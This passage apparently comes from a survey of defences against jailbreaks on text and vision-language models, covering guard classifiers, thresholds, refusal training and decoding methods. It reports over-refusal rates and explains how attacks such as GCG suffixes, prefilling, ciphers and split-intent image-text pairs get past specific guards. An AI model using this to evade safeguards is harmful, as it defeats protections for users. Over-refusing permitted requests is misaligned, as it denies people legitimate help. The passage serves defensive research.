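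Wang and colleagues tested the other text detectors against the same nine attacks, with Llama 3 8B as the protected model. The table shows how often each detector missed each attack. The collected prompts are jailbreaks that people had shared online. LLM-Fuzzer mutates human-written templates, and DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking fragments. X-Teaming uses several AI agents that adjust their approach over multiple turns.

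| Detector | Collected prompts | GCG | LLM-Fuzzer | DrAttack | Requests in Bengali | X-Teaming | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Llama Guard | 56% | 39% | 68% | 84% | 95% | 100% | 70.4% |
| GradSafe | 60% | 77% | 58% | 42% | 92% | 99% | 64.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 26% | 2% | 81% | 66% | 58% | 91% | 49.0% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 98% | 35.2% |
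| GuardReasoner | 1% | 0% | 2% | 36% | 35% | 96% | 28.0% |

The percentages show which kinds of attack each signal misses, but they are not attack success rates, because the model would still have refused some of these requests. SmoothLLM stopped nearly all GCG prompts, as expected from its design, but few of the LLM-Fuzzer templates. Average attack success was higher with SmoothLLM than with no guardrail (30.3% against 23.7%), and the whole increase came from ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack.

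GradSafe missed 77% of GCG prompts but only 4% of those from AutoDAN, which also optimises its prompts but keeps them readable. One possible explanation, which Wang and colleagues did not test, is that a GCG suffix already pushes the model to begin by agreeing, so the gradient for "Sure" no longer looks like that of a refused request.

GuardReasoner, a guard classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best on average. However, it added more delay than most of the others, and the X-Teaming attack still got past it 96% of the time. The review lists JailGuard but doesn't test it, so it provides no independent check of the developers' figures.

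### Guards that read images

A guard that reads only text cannot screen requests that reach a VLM as images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured the effect by giving guards the same 100 harmful requests as text and then as images. The text version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the written requests and none of those in images. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, which reads both text and images, blocked 99 in each format. The protected model refused most of the requests the text guard missed, so a test of final answers alone would have shown little difference between the guards.

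Developers now have many such guards. Meta released Llama Guard 3 Vision in 2024 and Llama Guard 4 in 2025. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the reasoning approach to video and audio. They first trained their guard on 181,000 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and discourage needless length. Smaller guards have also become fast. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's guard takes an average of 76 milliseconds to judge an image with text, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4.

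Several recent guards wrongly flag many harmless requests, and a guard can do this even if it blocks 99 of 100 harmful ones. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) used 428 harmless pairs of images and prompts in which the image or the prompt may look unsafe on its own. PerceptGuard, which the paper introduces, flagged the fewest of the six guards tested, at 42.5%. Nemotron-Guard-3.5, apparently the same NVIDIA model, flagged 78.3%. These pairs are deliberately difficult, and an ordinary user would see far fewer false alarms. NVIDIA's own report gives low false-alarm rates on MMMU and AI2D, two sets of questions about academic material and diagrams, but names DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, as the main failure.

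*Omni-UBench* (2026) examined what triggers the false alarms. One test used harmless questions about images and other media that contained wording similar to known jailbreaks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a guard, flagged 37% of them, and MiMo-V2.5 flagged 15%. Another test used inputs in which meaningless filler replaced all the harmful content. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of these inputs on average, and the guard MultiGuard flagged 77%.

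The masking result also casts doubt on high detection rates. A guard that still flags most inputs after their harmful content is masked would score well on the original test set without recognising the harm. It may have learned the format of the test set or the typical phrasing of jailbreaks, and an attacker can change both. Stronger models did much better, but GPT-4o-mini, for example, still flagged 19% of masked text prompts, which is a high rate for inputs with no meaning.

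### Harm in the combination of image and text

*Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025) points out that harmful text can make a neutral image unsafe, and a harmful image can do the same to neutral text. Split-intent attacks are harder to detect because both the image and the text look harmless.

The request "Write something to encourage her to jump" is harmless with a photograph of a woman on a diving board, but it could help to kill someone if the photograph shows a woman on the outer side of a bridge railing. The bridge photograph is harmless in other contexts, such as a question about how to get her help. Separate text and image filters cannot get all three cases right. To stop the dangerous pair, either the text filter has to block the request, which also blocks the diving-board case, or the image filter has to block the bridge photograph, which also blocks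 the question about getting help. Only a detector that reads the text and image together can tell these cases apart.

Perplexity doesn't help here, because the sentence is normal English. SmoothLLM changes letters in the sentence but leaves the meaning of the pair intact. JailGuard does at least examine answers that depend on both the image and the text, but a model that fails to detect the danger will probably write an encouraging message for every rotated and blurred copy, and the request will pass. Gradients and hidden states could in principle reflect the combination if the model that computes them recognises it and the developer has included such pairs among the reference examples. These are inferences from how the detectors work, since the tests of SmoothLLM and GradSafe contain no images and JailGuard's image attacks contain no pairs of this kind.

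Guard classifiers that read both the picture and the prompt are the most direct solution, but they may not combine the two correctly. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* found that Llama Guard 4 did very well against attacks confined to one modality but struggled with substitution ciphers that hide a request across both. Such a cipher is harder than the bridge example because the guard must decode the request before judging it. The harmless pairs in *Multi2AV-Safety* reveal the opposite mistake. A guard that adds up suspicious signs from the picture and the prompt will catch many dangerous pairs but also flag many whose combined meaning is innocent.

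### Setting the threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, and a developer has to decide how high it must be before the system blocks a request. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and blocks more harmless requests. The right setting depends on the traffic, partly because attacks are rare in most of it. Let TPR be the share of attacks that a detector catches, FPR the share of harmless requests that it flags, and π the share of attacks among all requests. The share of flagged requests that really are attacks is then

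$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

In JailGuard's text data, 40% of the inputs are attacks, and the formula gives a precision of 81%, as reported. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.6% of the requests blocked by the same detector at the same threshold would be attacks. It would block about 160 harmless requests for each attack it caught. A public chatbot would need a far lower false-alarm rate than JailGuard's 14%.

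Error rates also depend on the kind of requests a guardrail receives. Wang and colleagues measured false alarms on AlpacaEval, which contains everyday instructions, and on OR-Bench, which contains borderline requests. No guardrail flagged more than 8.3% of AlpacaEval, but one flagged 22.1% of OR-Bench. A developer who chose that guardrail based on its results on everyday instructions would see more false alarms than expected on a medical or legal help line, where many legitimate questions sound harmful.

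In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained text detectors on one pool of jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts, and kept three other datasets out of both the training and the choice of threshold. No detector was best on every dataset. Fine-tuned language models were strongest overall, but a simple word-frequency method was competitive on a dataset where harmless prompts contained suspicious words such as "ignore" and "system". Akinrele and Gowda also distinguish how well a detector ranks prompts on average from how many attacks it catches at a fixed threshold, which research papers often merge. A detector may rank attacks above harmless prompts quite well on average and still miss most attacks at the strict threshold needed for real traffic.

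Calibration can help a developer interpret the score. If a calibrated detector gives a group of prompts a score of 0.9, about 90% of them are attacks. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the raw score by a constant fitted to held-out data before converting it into a probability. This leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged, so it cannot make a detector better at telling attacks from harmless requests. The correction is also less reliable the more later requests differ from the held-out data.

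Benchmark results can hide how hard it is to choose a threshold. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses different thresholds for different benchmarks when turning the guard's risk score into a verdict. That is a reasonable way to compare guards when test sets define harm differently, but an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing what the next request will look like. A safer procedure is to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate on a sample of the service's own harmless traffic, including images, and then measure how many attacks the detector still catches. Akinrele and Gowda also discuss sending uncertain cases to a slower model or a human reviewer, which avoids some wrong blocks but adds delay and work.

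## Training the model to refuse

Some input detectors, such as JailGuard and GradSafe, work only because the protected model already tends to refuse harmful requests. That tendency comes from safety training. In the simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect suitable refusals and train the model to reproduce them. In preference alignment, each training example contains a request, an answer that a human or AI judge preferred, and one that the judge rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal or a safe alternative.

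### Learning from pairs of answers

The older method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and learns from the pairs directly. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, use this loss for a VLM:

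$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(Y_p\mid x_I,x_T)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_p\mid x_I,x_T)}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(Y_r\mid x_I,x_T)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_r\mid x_I,x_T)}\right).$$

The request consists of an image x_I and a text x_T. The preferred and rejected answers are Y_p and Y_r. f_θ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, and f_ref gives it under a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how close the model must stay to the reference. For a text-only model, x_I is omitted.

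At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times as likely and the harmful answer a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, as long as the harmful answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

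DPO teaches the model which answers to prefer for the requests in its training data. The formula has no term for jailbreaks, and the preference is not guaranteed to carry over to requests in other forms.

### How visual tuning weakens safety

Developers often build a VLM by connecting an image encoder to a language model that has already had safety training. They then train the model on questions and answers about pictures, which is called visual instruction tuning. Images can get past refusals the model learned from text, and this tuning may also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests written in plain text.

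Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three VLMs with the language models they were built on. They used 40 harmful questions, alone and with each of four jailbreak prompts, and labelled all 1,800 answers by hand. Every VLM gave harmful answers more often than its language model. LLaVA-1.5 gave 27.5% more than its language model, Vicuna, with the jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them. The VLMs received either a relevant picture or a blank one. With jailbreak prompts, the blank picture led to more harmful answers, so harmful content in the image can't explain the difference between the VLMs and their language models.

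In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed Llama 2 Chat 7B through visual tuning, after removing every training example that a text or image safety classifier flagged. They also tried several ways of restoring safety, including supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, a set of images with safe answers. To make the effect of DPO easier to isolate, they used Tulu 2, a model of the same design that had not been through RLHF.

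| Model and training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, before visual tuning | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat, visual tuning | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, visual tuning mixed with VLGuard | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, visual tuning, then VLGuard | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu 2, visual tuning | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
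| Tulu 2, visual tuning, then DPO on text preferences | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| Tulu 2, visual tuning, then DPO on SPA-VL | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Attack success on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, although the training data contained almost nothing harmful. The model also refused harmless requests much less often. It therefore seems to have lost some of its general readiness to refuse, which had been excessive, as well as some of its ability to recognise harm.

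Lee and colleagues also looked for where the damage occurred. Earlier research had linked layers 6 to 14 of the language model with recognising and declining harmful requests. After visual tuning, the hidden states in these layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the originals. Some higher layers had changed even more, but freezing those during tuning did not prevent the loss of safety. Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced the loss, mainly for text and only modestly for images. This fits the idea of two separate problems, since protecting the old weights preserves what the model learned about text but can't supply knowledge about harmful pictures that it never had.

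### Preference data with images

*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a preference dataset to supply that knowledge. It has 100,788 examples, 93,258 of them for training, and covers 53 narrow categories of harm. An automated process searched a large public image collection for pictures matching each category. Google's Gemini then wrote an easy question, a harder question and a harder statement about each picture. Twelve VLMs supplied the answers, and GPT-4V judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, to choose the better one for harmlessness and helpfulness.

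A safety classifier rated 42% of the rejected answers and 12% of the preferred ones unsafe, so the model often learns to prefer the less harmful of two answers, which isn't always a safe one. The variety of answers mattered a lot. In tests with about 10,000 examples, a model trained on answers from the three safest VLMs gave harmful answers to 65% of text requests that included a phrase telling it to begin by agreeing. With answers from all twelve VLMs, the rate was 6.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see bad answers to learn to avoid them.

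In the developers' tests, DPO cut the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 from 20.5% to 0.6% on MM-SafetyBench, and from 98% to zero on AdvBench, a set of harmful text requests. These gains took a lot of data. With 1,000 training examples, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was still 18.8%. It fell to 4.5% with 5,000 examples and 0.6% with 30,000. With the full 90,000 it was 1.5%, so safety had stopped improving.

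Zhang and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained the language model together with the projector that connects the two. Training the projector made almost no difference on text, but on images that combined a harmful picture with harmful words, it cut attack success from 5.4% to 1.2%. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, also describes a method that combines DPO with adversarial training of the image encoder.

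Lee and colleagues tested the SPA-VL data independently. DPO on SPA-VL lowered attack success on images from 95.4% to 14.0%, while DPO on text preferences barely changed it. This is good evidence that training a VLM to refuse has to include images. The 14% is much higher than the SPA-VL developers' figure, but the models and test sets differ. Even on MM-SafetyBench, attack success before training was 96% in one paper and 20.5% in the other, so the absolute rates are hardly comparable.

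### Training against the worst-case image

SPA-VL trains the model on ordinary harmful requests, but an attacker can search for an image that defeats this training. Adversarial training runs a similar search while the model is being trained. For text, HarmBench generated optimised suffixes at every training step and added them to the data, but searching over discrete tokens is slow. The search is easier for images because pixels can vary continuously.

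Adversary-aware DPO (ADPO), the method of Weng and colleagues, has an inner and an outer step. The inner step looks for the small change δ to the image that most favours the rejected answer:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\log f_\theta(Y_r\mid x_I+\delta,x_T).$$

The limit ε keeps the change small enough to preserve the picture's meaning. The search moves each pixel slightly in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely, brings the image back within the limit if necessary, and repeats.

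The outer step trains the model to prefer the refusal despite this change:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(Y_p\mid x_I+\delta^*,x_T)}{f_{\mathrm{AT}}(Y_p\mid x_I,x_T)}-\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(Y_r\mid x_I+\delta^*,x_T)}{f_{\mathrm{AT}}(Y_r\mid x_I,x_T)}\right).$$

The model being trained receives the altered image, and the reference model receives the original. Weng and colleagues also depart from plain DPO by first training the reference model to give safe answers to altered harmful images and normal answers to ordinary requests. The subscript AT refers to this adversarial training.

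ADPO closely matches what Chen and colleagues call "adversarially augmented preference alignment". Weng and colleagues tested it on two LLaVA models, using 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary examples for training. The table shows attack success for LLaVA-1.5-7B and its scores on two tests of ordinary questions about images, where higher scores are better.

| Training | Image optimised for each request | Mixed typographic and generated images | Text jailbreak with an image | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
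|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84.0% | 55.1% | 42.0% | 29.9 | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0% | 10.3% | 27.1% | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| Plain DPO | 33.0% | 8.8% | 9.6% | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO with altered images only | 8.5% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| DPO with the adversarial reference only | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| ADPO (both) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.2 | 48.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning stopped most attacks that used ready-made images but was almost useless against an optimised image. An evaluation that used only fixed attacks would have missed this weakness. ADPO nearly eliminated both kinds of attack but lowered the LLaVABench score by about a fifth. Weng and colleagues call the trade-off slight, which seems an understatement. They suggest that adversarial training makes the model more cautious with harmless questions.

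Some of the improvement may come from differences other than the worst-case search. The two versions with the adversarial reference used a β of 0.01, against 0.1 for plain DPO, which left the model freer to move away from its reference. The comparison also lacks a control in which the reference had the same extra safety training on unaltered images.

### Changing what happens inside the model

*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) edits only a small set of weights so that internal signals associated with harmful requests lead to a refusal. It works for text models and vision-language models.

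Each layer of a language model contains a block that ends by multiplying a vector k by a matrix of weights W. The vector k can be interpreted as a key that represents something the model has recognised, and the result Wk as the information retrieved for it. EVA first uses GPT-4o to identify the harmful word in a request, such as "hack". It places the word in varied sentences and averages the resulting keys. For a harmful image, it selects the image token (the vector for one patch of the picture) that receives the most attention from the harmful word, and takes its key in the same way. EVA then uses optimisation to find a block output that would make the model write a stock refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

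With the harmful keys in a matrix K and the desired outputs in a matrix V, the new weights are

$$\widehat{W}=W+(V-WK)\,K^{\top}\left(C+KK^{\top}\right)^{-1}.$$

The bracket V − WK is the intended change. The matrix C summarises keys from ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, and limits how much the edit changes the outputs for them. In the simplest case, there is one key of length 1, and C is c times the identity matrix. The edit then moves the output for that key 1/(1 + c) of the way to the refusal, so it has less effect on directions that the model uses often. EVA spreads the edit over several layers.

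On MM-SafetyBench images that combined pictures with words, EVA reduced attack success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 51% to zero. A version that edited only the text keys reduced it to 22%. EVA was less effective on LLaVA-1.5, where 13% of these attacks still worked, about the same as after fine-tuning on VLGuard. Its main advantage over such fine-tuning is that it needs less data and time. EVA used 200 examples and took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 2,977 examples and two hours for VLGuard. It also did less harm to Qwen2.5-VL's general ability, as measured by MM-Vet-v2, where the score fell from 56.9 to 55.5 with EVA and to 46.6 with VLGuard.

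But the edit is sensitive to the number of image tokens used per example. InternVL3.5-8B kept its MM-Vet-v2 score of about 69 with one token, but its score fell to 45 with two and 20 with three. One reason may be that C contains keys from text alone, so it does not directly protect ordinary visual information. The refusals also need to be uniform. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give explanations tailored to each request, 21% of GCG attacks succeeded, compared with under 1% when they trained it to give a single stock sentence.

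Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2024, also act on internal representations. Developers train the model so that the hidden states behind harmful content move away from their original values, while those for ordinary text stay close to theirs. This should interrupt the harmful answer however the attacker phrased the request. The training does not aim for a particular refusal, so the model may produce nonsense instead of politely refusing.

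Wang and colleagues used circuit breakers as a baseline for text models only. On Vicuna, the difference in average attack success was negligible, at 7.3% with circuit breakers and 6.7% with EVA. Circuit breakers damaged general ability more than EVA did, lowering Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.77 to 5.25. These results come from the developers of a competing method, so they may not show circuit breakers at their best.

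### How far the training generalises

Safety training transfers fairly well from one kind of harm to another. Wang and colleagues edited models on a single category, such as cybercrime, and found fewer successful attacks in the other categories too. The keys for different harms lay close together inside the model, which may explain the transfer.

Protection transfers less well from one attack format to another. Wang and colleagues made one version of EVA using only harmful pictures and another using only images of harmful words. On InternVL3.5, the picture version cut the success rate of picture attacks from 14% to 3%, but reduced that of word attacks only from 48% to 36%. The word version cut the success rate of word attacks to 2%, but reduced that of picture attacks only to 13%. A developer who trains against FigStep-style images therefore can't assume that the model will refuse harmful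 pictures.

Safety training on images does not reliably protect against text attacks either. Lee and colleagues found that mixing VLGuard into visual tuning brought attack success down to 3.1% on images but left it at 44.8% on text. Similarly, in the ADPO experiments, adding altered images to the DPO loss without the adversarial reference hardly helped against text jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5.

Attackers can also adapt to the trained model. Wang and colleagues repeated their attacks directly against the edited models. The text attacks were GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR (in which a second language model revises the prompt), and the attack on LLaVA used optimised images. The rates are averages over four sets of requests.

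| Model | Before EVA | EVA, prepared attacks | EVA, attacks repeated on the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, images | 63.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |

The defence worked much better than no defence, but the apparent zero success rate for attacks on LLaVA rose to one in eight. The attackers also used the same settings as before, so the test gives little evidence about how the defence would perform against someone who puts in more effort or designs an attack around EVA. The method assumes that a disguised request still activates the model's representation of a harmful concept. This is plausible for a fluent rewrite, but more doubtful for a cipher or for a request like the one with the bridge photograph, which contains no harmful word.

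The more forceful methods cause serious over-refusal. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on VLGuard after visual tuning gave the lowest attack success, 0.7% for both text and images, but the model then refused 73% of the harmless requests in XSTest. DPO on SPA-VL raised such refusals from 14% to 42%. Zhang and colleagues had reported that helpfulness improved as they added data, so a general rating of helpfulness can't replace a test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested EVA's general ability but did not use such a test.

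After the VLGuard fine-tuning, the average score on three visual tests fell from 64 to 42. Nearly all of this drop came from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61 to 2. The other two scores fell by three to five points. Such a loss of general ability can be hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped answering in the expected format rather than become worse at interpreting images.

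Lee and colleagues found a better balance between safety and general ability by averaging the weights of two models, with 40% from the safety-tuned one and 60% from one tuned for conversation about images. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did against the safety-tuned model, or less often, and general ability was notably higher. They chose the proportions using scores on safety and ability benchmarks, so the result needs to be confirmed on new data.

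### Who can change the weights

A company that rents a closed model can filter its inputs or check its answers, but it can retrain the model only if the developer offers a way. With an open model, anyone who downloads the weights can add safety training or remove it. If tuning on carefully filtered image data can raise attack success on text fivefold, removing the refusals on purpose probably isn't difficult. Visual tuning is only one kind of later training, but it shows why developers should repeat their safety tests after every change to the weights. Pantazopoulos and colleagues recommend including safety in every training stage, or at least the last one.

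Refusal training adds no delay to an answer once it is complete, whereas JailGuard needs eight trial answers. But a trained refusal has no threshold that an operator can adjust for a medical help line or a children's app. Changing what the model refuses requires more training or another edit, followed by new tests of everything else the model does.

Of the other two layers, one acts on the trained model's input and the other on its output, and many of their methods rely on the model's refusals. Some decoding methods also use a safety-tuned copy of the model while it generates text. Wang and colleagues found that JailGuard lowered the success rate of optimised images on LLaVA-1.5 only from 71% to 56% for HarmBench requests. The drop may have been small because they used JailGuard's default settings, which may not have suited the model, and because LLaVA's safety training is weak.

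## Steering and checking the output

The generation layer has two kinds of defence. Steering the choice of tokens usually requires access to the model's probabilities or internal states, but anyone who receives a finished answer can check it before passing it on.

### Why the first tokens matter

A model chooses each token based on the request and everything it has written so far, so it usually helps after opening with "Sure, here is" and refuses after opening with "I cannot". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens. In one of its case studies, pushing a model without safety training to open with a refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained model.

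*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons for this pattern. People tend to begin refusals with the rejection, so refusals in the training data follow the same order. RLHF and DPO penalise large departures from the reference model, which favours changing only a few tokens. And because early tokens strongly influence later ones, changing a few early ones is enough.

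Attackers exploit the same pattern. GCG suffixes target these opening tokens. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer and the model continues from there.

### SafeDecoding

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that an attack on Vicuna made "Sure" by far the most likely first word, but words such as "Sorry" were still among the more likely alternatives. Their method uses a safety-tuned copy of the model to raise the probability of these refusal words.

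To make the copy, they took 36 harmful requests from 18 categories and had the model answer them. GPT-4 kept only the answers that refused, and a light fine-tuning on these produced the copy. When a user sends a request, both models compute probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding compares their lists of likeliest tokens, extending both until they share at least five. It then scores each shared token x as follows:

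$$P_n(x\mid x_{1:n-1})=p_\theta(x\mid x_{1:n-1})+\alpha\left(p_{\theta'}(x\mid x_{1:n-1})-p_\theta(x\mid x_{1:n-1})\right).$$

Here p_θ is the probability under the original model, p_θ′ is the probability under the copy, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the original model gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.6 and a refusing one 0.3, while the copy gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the compliant opening scores 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 and the refusing one scores 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the refusal is now more likely.

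A weight of 0.5 averages the two models' probabilities, and a weight of 1 reproduces the copy's. Xu and colleagues used 3, which pushes the scores well past the copy's probabilities. In the example, the scores would be −0.9 and 1.8. Neither score is a valid probability, but a decoder that always takes the highest-scoring token will still choose the refusal. SafeDecoding corrects only the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest. This kept the added time per token to 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

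The table shows attack success on Vicuna. Self-Examination checks the output by having the model judge whether its own answer is harmful. DeepInception hides the request in nested layers of fiction, and SAP30 and the template attack use ready-made prompts.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Examination | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 12% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 4% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 12% | 4% |
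| DeepInception | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 16% | 9% |
| Template | 40% | 12% | 5% |

These rates come from keyword grading, which unduly favours SafeDecoding because the method makes answers open with refusal phrases. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied. They call such cases rare, but 31 in 250 is 12%, and a keyword grader would count all of them as safe. GPT-4's harmfulness ratings are more convincing evidence, with the average for AutoDAN falling from 4.92 to 1.08 on a scale of 1 to 5.

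SafeDecoding slightly lowered the MT-Bench score for conversation, from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2. Xu and colleagues expect attackers to try to get around the method, and suggest choosing α and the number of corrected tokens at random to make this harder. Prefilling is an obvious threat, because the correction would start only after the words the attacker supplied.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) also acts early in the answer but replaces the refusing phrase with an explicit assessment of the user's intent. The model then writes down a decision that determines how it answers, so safety no longer depends on the choice of one or two opening words.

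### Steering a vision-language model

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding only on text and leave open whether it would work for models that accept images. If developers train the safe copy only on refusals of written requests, it may comply with a harmful picture just as the original does. The two models' outputs would then be nearly the same, so the formula would change almost nothing.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Immune*, steer VLMs with a separate reward model that scores the safety of text. For each new token, Immune takes ten candidates from the VLM. It estimates how safe the finished answer would be if the VLM chose candidate z and then continued as usual. The probability of z becomes

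$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{\pi(z\mid s)}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{Q(s,z)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where s is the input plus the answer so far, π is the VLM's own probability, Q is the estimated safety and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The α here has the opposite effect to the one in SafeDecoding, because a smaller value gives more weight to safety. Suppose the VLM again gives 0.6 to a compliant opening and 0.3 to a refusing one, and the refusal's safety score is higher by 1. With α at 1, the probabilities become about 0.42 and 0.58. Immune applies this rule throughout the answer, so it can still intervene if the model refuses at first and then changes course.

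The table gives attack success before and after adding Immune. The text jailbreaks come from JailBreakV-28K, and each is paired with an image. The optimised images were perturbed with no limit on the size of the change. Ghosal and colleagues generated three answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

| Model | Text jailbreaks | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | Optimised images |
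|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.4% → 2.1% | 53.9% → 3.5% | 58.6% → 4.2% | 67.3% → 17.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.3% → 2.5% | 47.9% → 3.9% | 14.7% → 1.2% | 64.8% → 16.0% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.2% → 18.3% | 23.0% → 11.0% | 12.0% → 4.4% | 61.2% → 23.0% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.6% → 32.9% | 24.0% → 14.2% | 21.2% → 9.5% | 70.1% → 26.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 23.0% → 8.6% | – | 24.0% → 3.2% | 49.5% → 17.0% |

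Immune worked much better on the LLaVA models than on MiniGPT-4. On MiniGPT-4-13B, more than half of the text jailbreaks based on logical argument still succeeded. In the same tests, CoCA, an earlier steering method that adjusts the VLM's output probabilities, made Qwen-VL more vulnerable to FigStep, raising the attack's success rate from 24% to 44%.

AdaShield, which only adds a defence prompt to the input, was nearly as effective as Immune on LLaVA-1.5, with an attack success rate of 4.8% on MM-SafetyBench. But it lowered the average MM-Vet score for ordinary questions about images from 34.1 to 27.3, while Immune lowered it only to 33.8. Immune was slower, raising the average response time from 3.5 to 5.0 seconds on LLaVA-1.5 and from 1.9 to 4.6 seconds on Qwen-VL.

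Ghosal and colleagues argue that steering has an advantage over safety training because it can respond to each prompt, whereas developers fix a model's weights before the attacker writes one. They also derive a bound on the loss of safety, though it weakens as the attacker's prompts move further from ordinary ones. The argument for steering seems too optimistic, because developers also fix the decoding rule and the reward model in advance, and an attacker who knows them can search for a prompt that leads to a harmful answer with a high safety score. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is open to attack and that they used only ready-made test sets, with no attacks designed to defeat this defence.

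*ETA* ("Evaluating Then Aligning"; Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) combines checking with steering. It first uses CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, to measure how closely the image matches a written list of unsafe categories. The VLM then answers as usual, and a reward model scores the answer. If both checks indicate harm, ETA discards the answer and starts a new one with "As an AI assistant,". The VLM generates five versions of each sentence, and ETA keeps the one with the best combined score for safety and relevance to the image.

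Ding and colleagues compared ETA with ECSO, which rewrites the image as text. The table shows how often a guard model judged LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers unsafe.

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL, harmful requests | 46.0% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures with words | 40.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| FigStep | 58.6% | 37.4% | 7.8% |
| FigStep with an added suffix | 62.0% | 59.0% | 22.6% |
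| Optimised image with harmful text | 97.5% | 95.0% | 22.5% |

ETA's opening phrase alone reduced unsafe answers on SPA-VL from 46% to 31%. Choosing among sentences without the phrase reduced them to 32%, and using both reduced them to 17%. With the phrase alone, the model often began by declining, then continued with "However" and the harmful content. SafeDecoding had the same problem, so steering only the opening of an answer is probably not enough.

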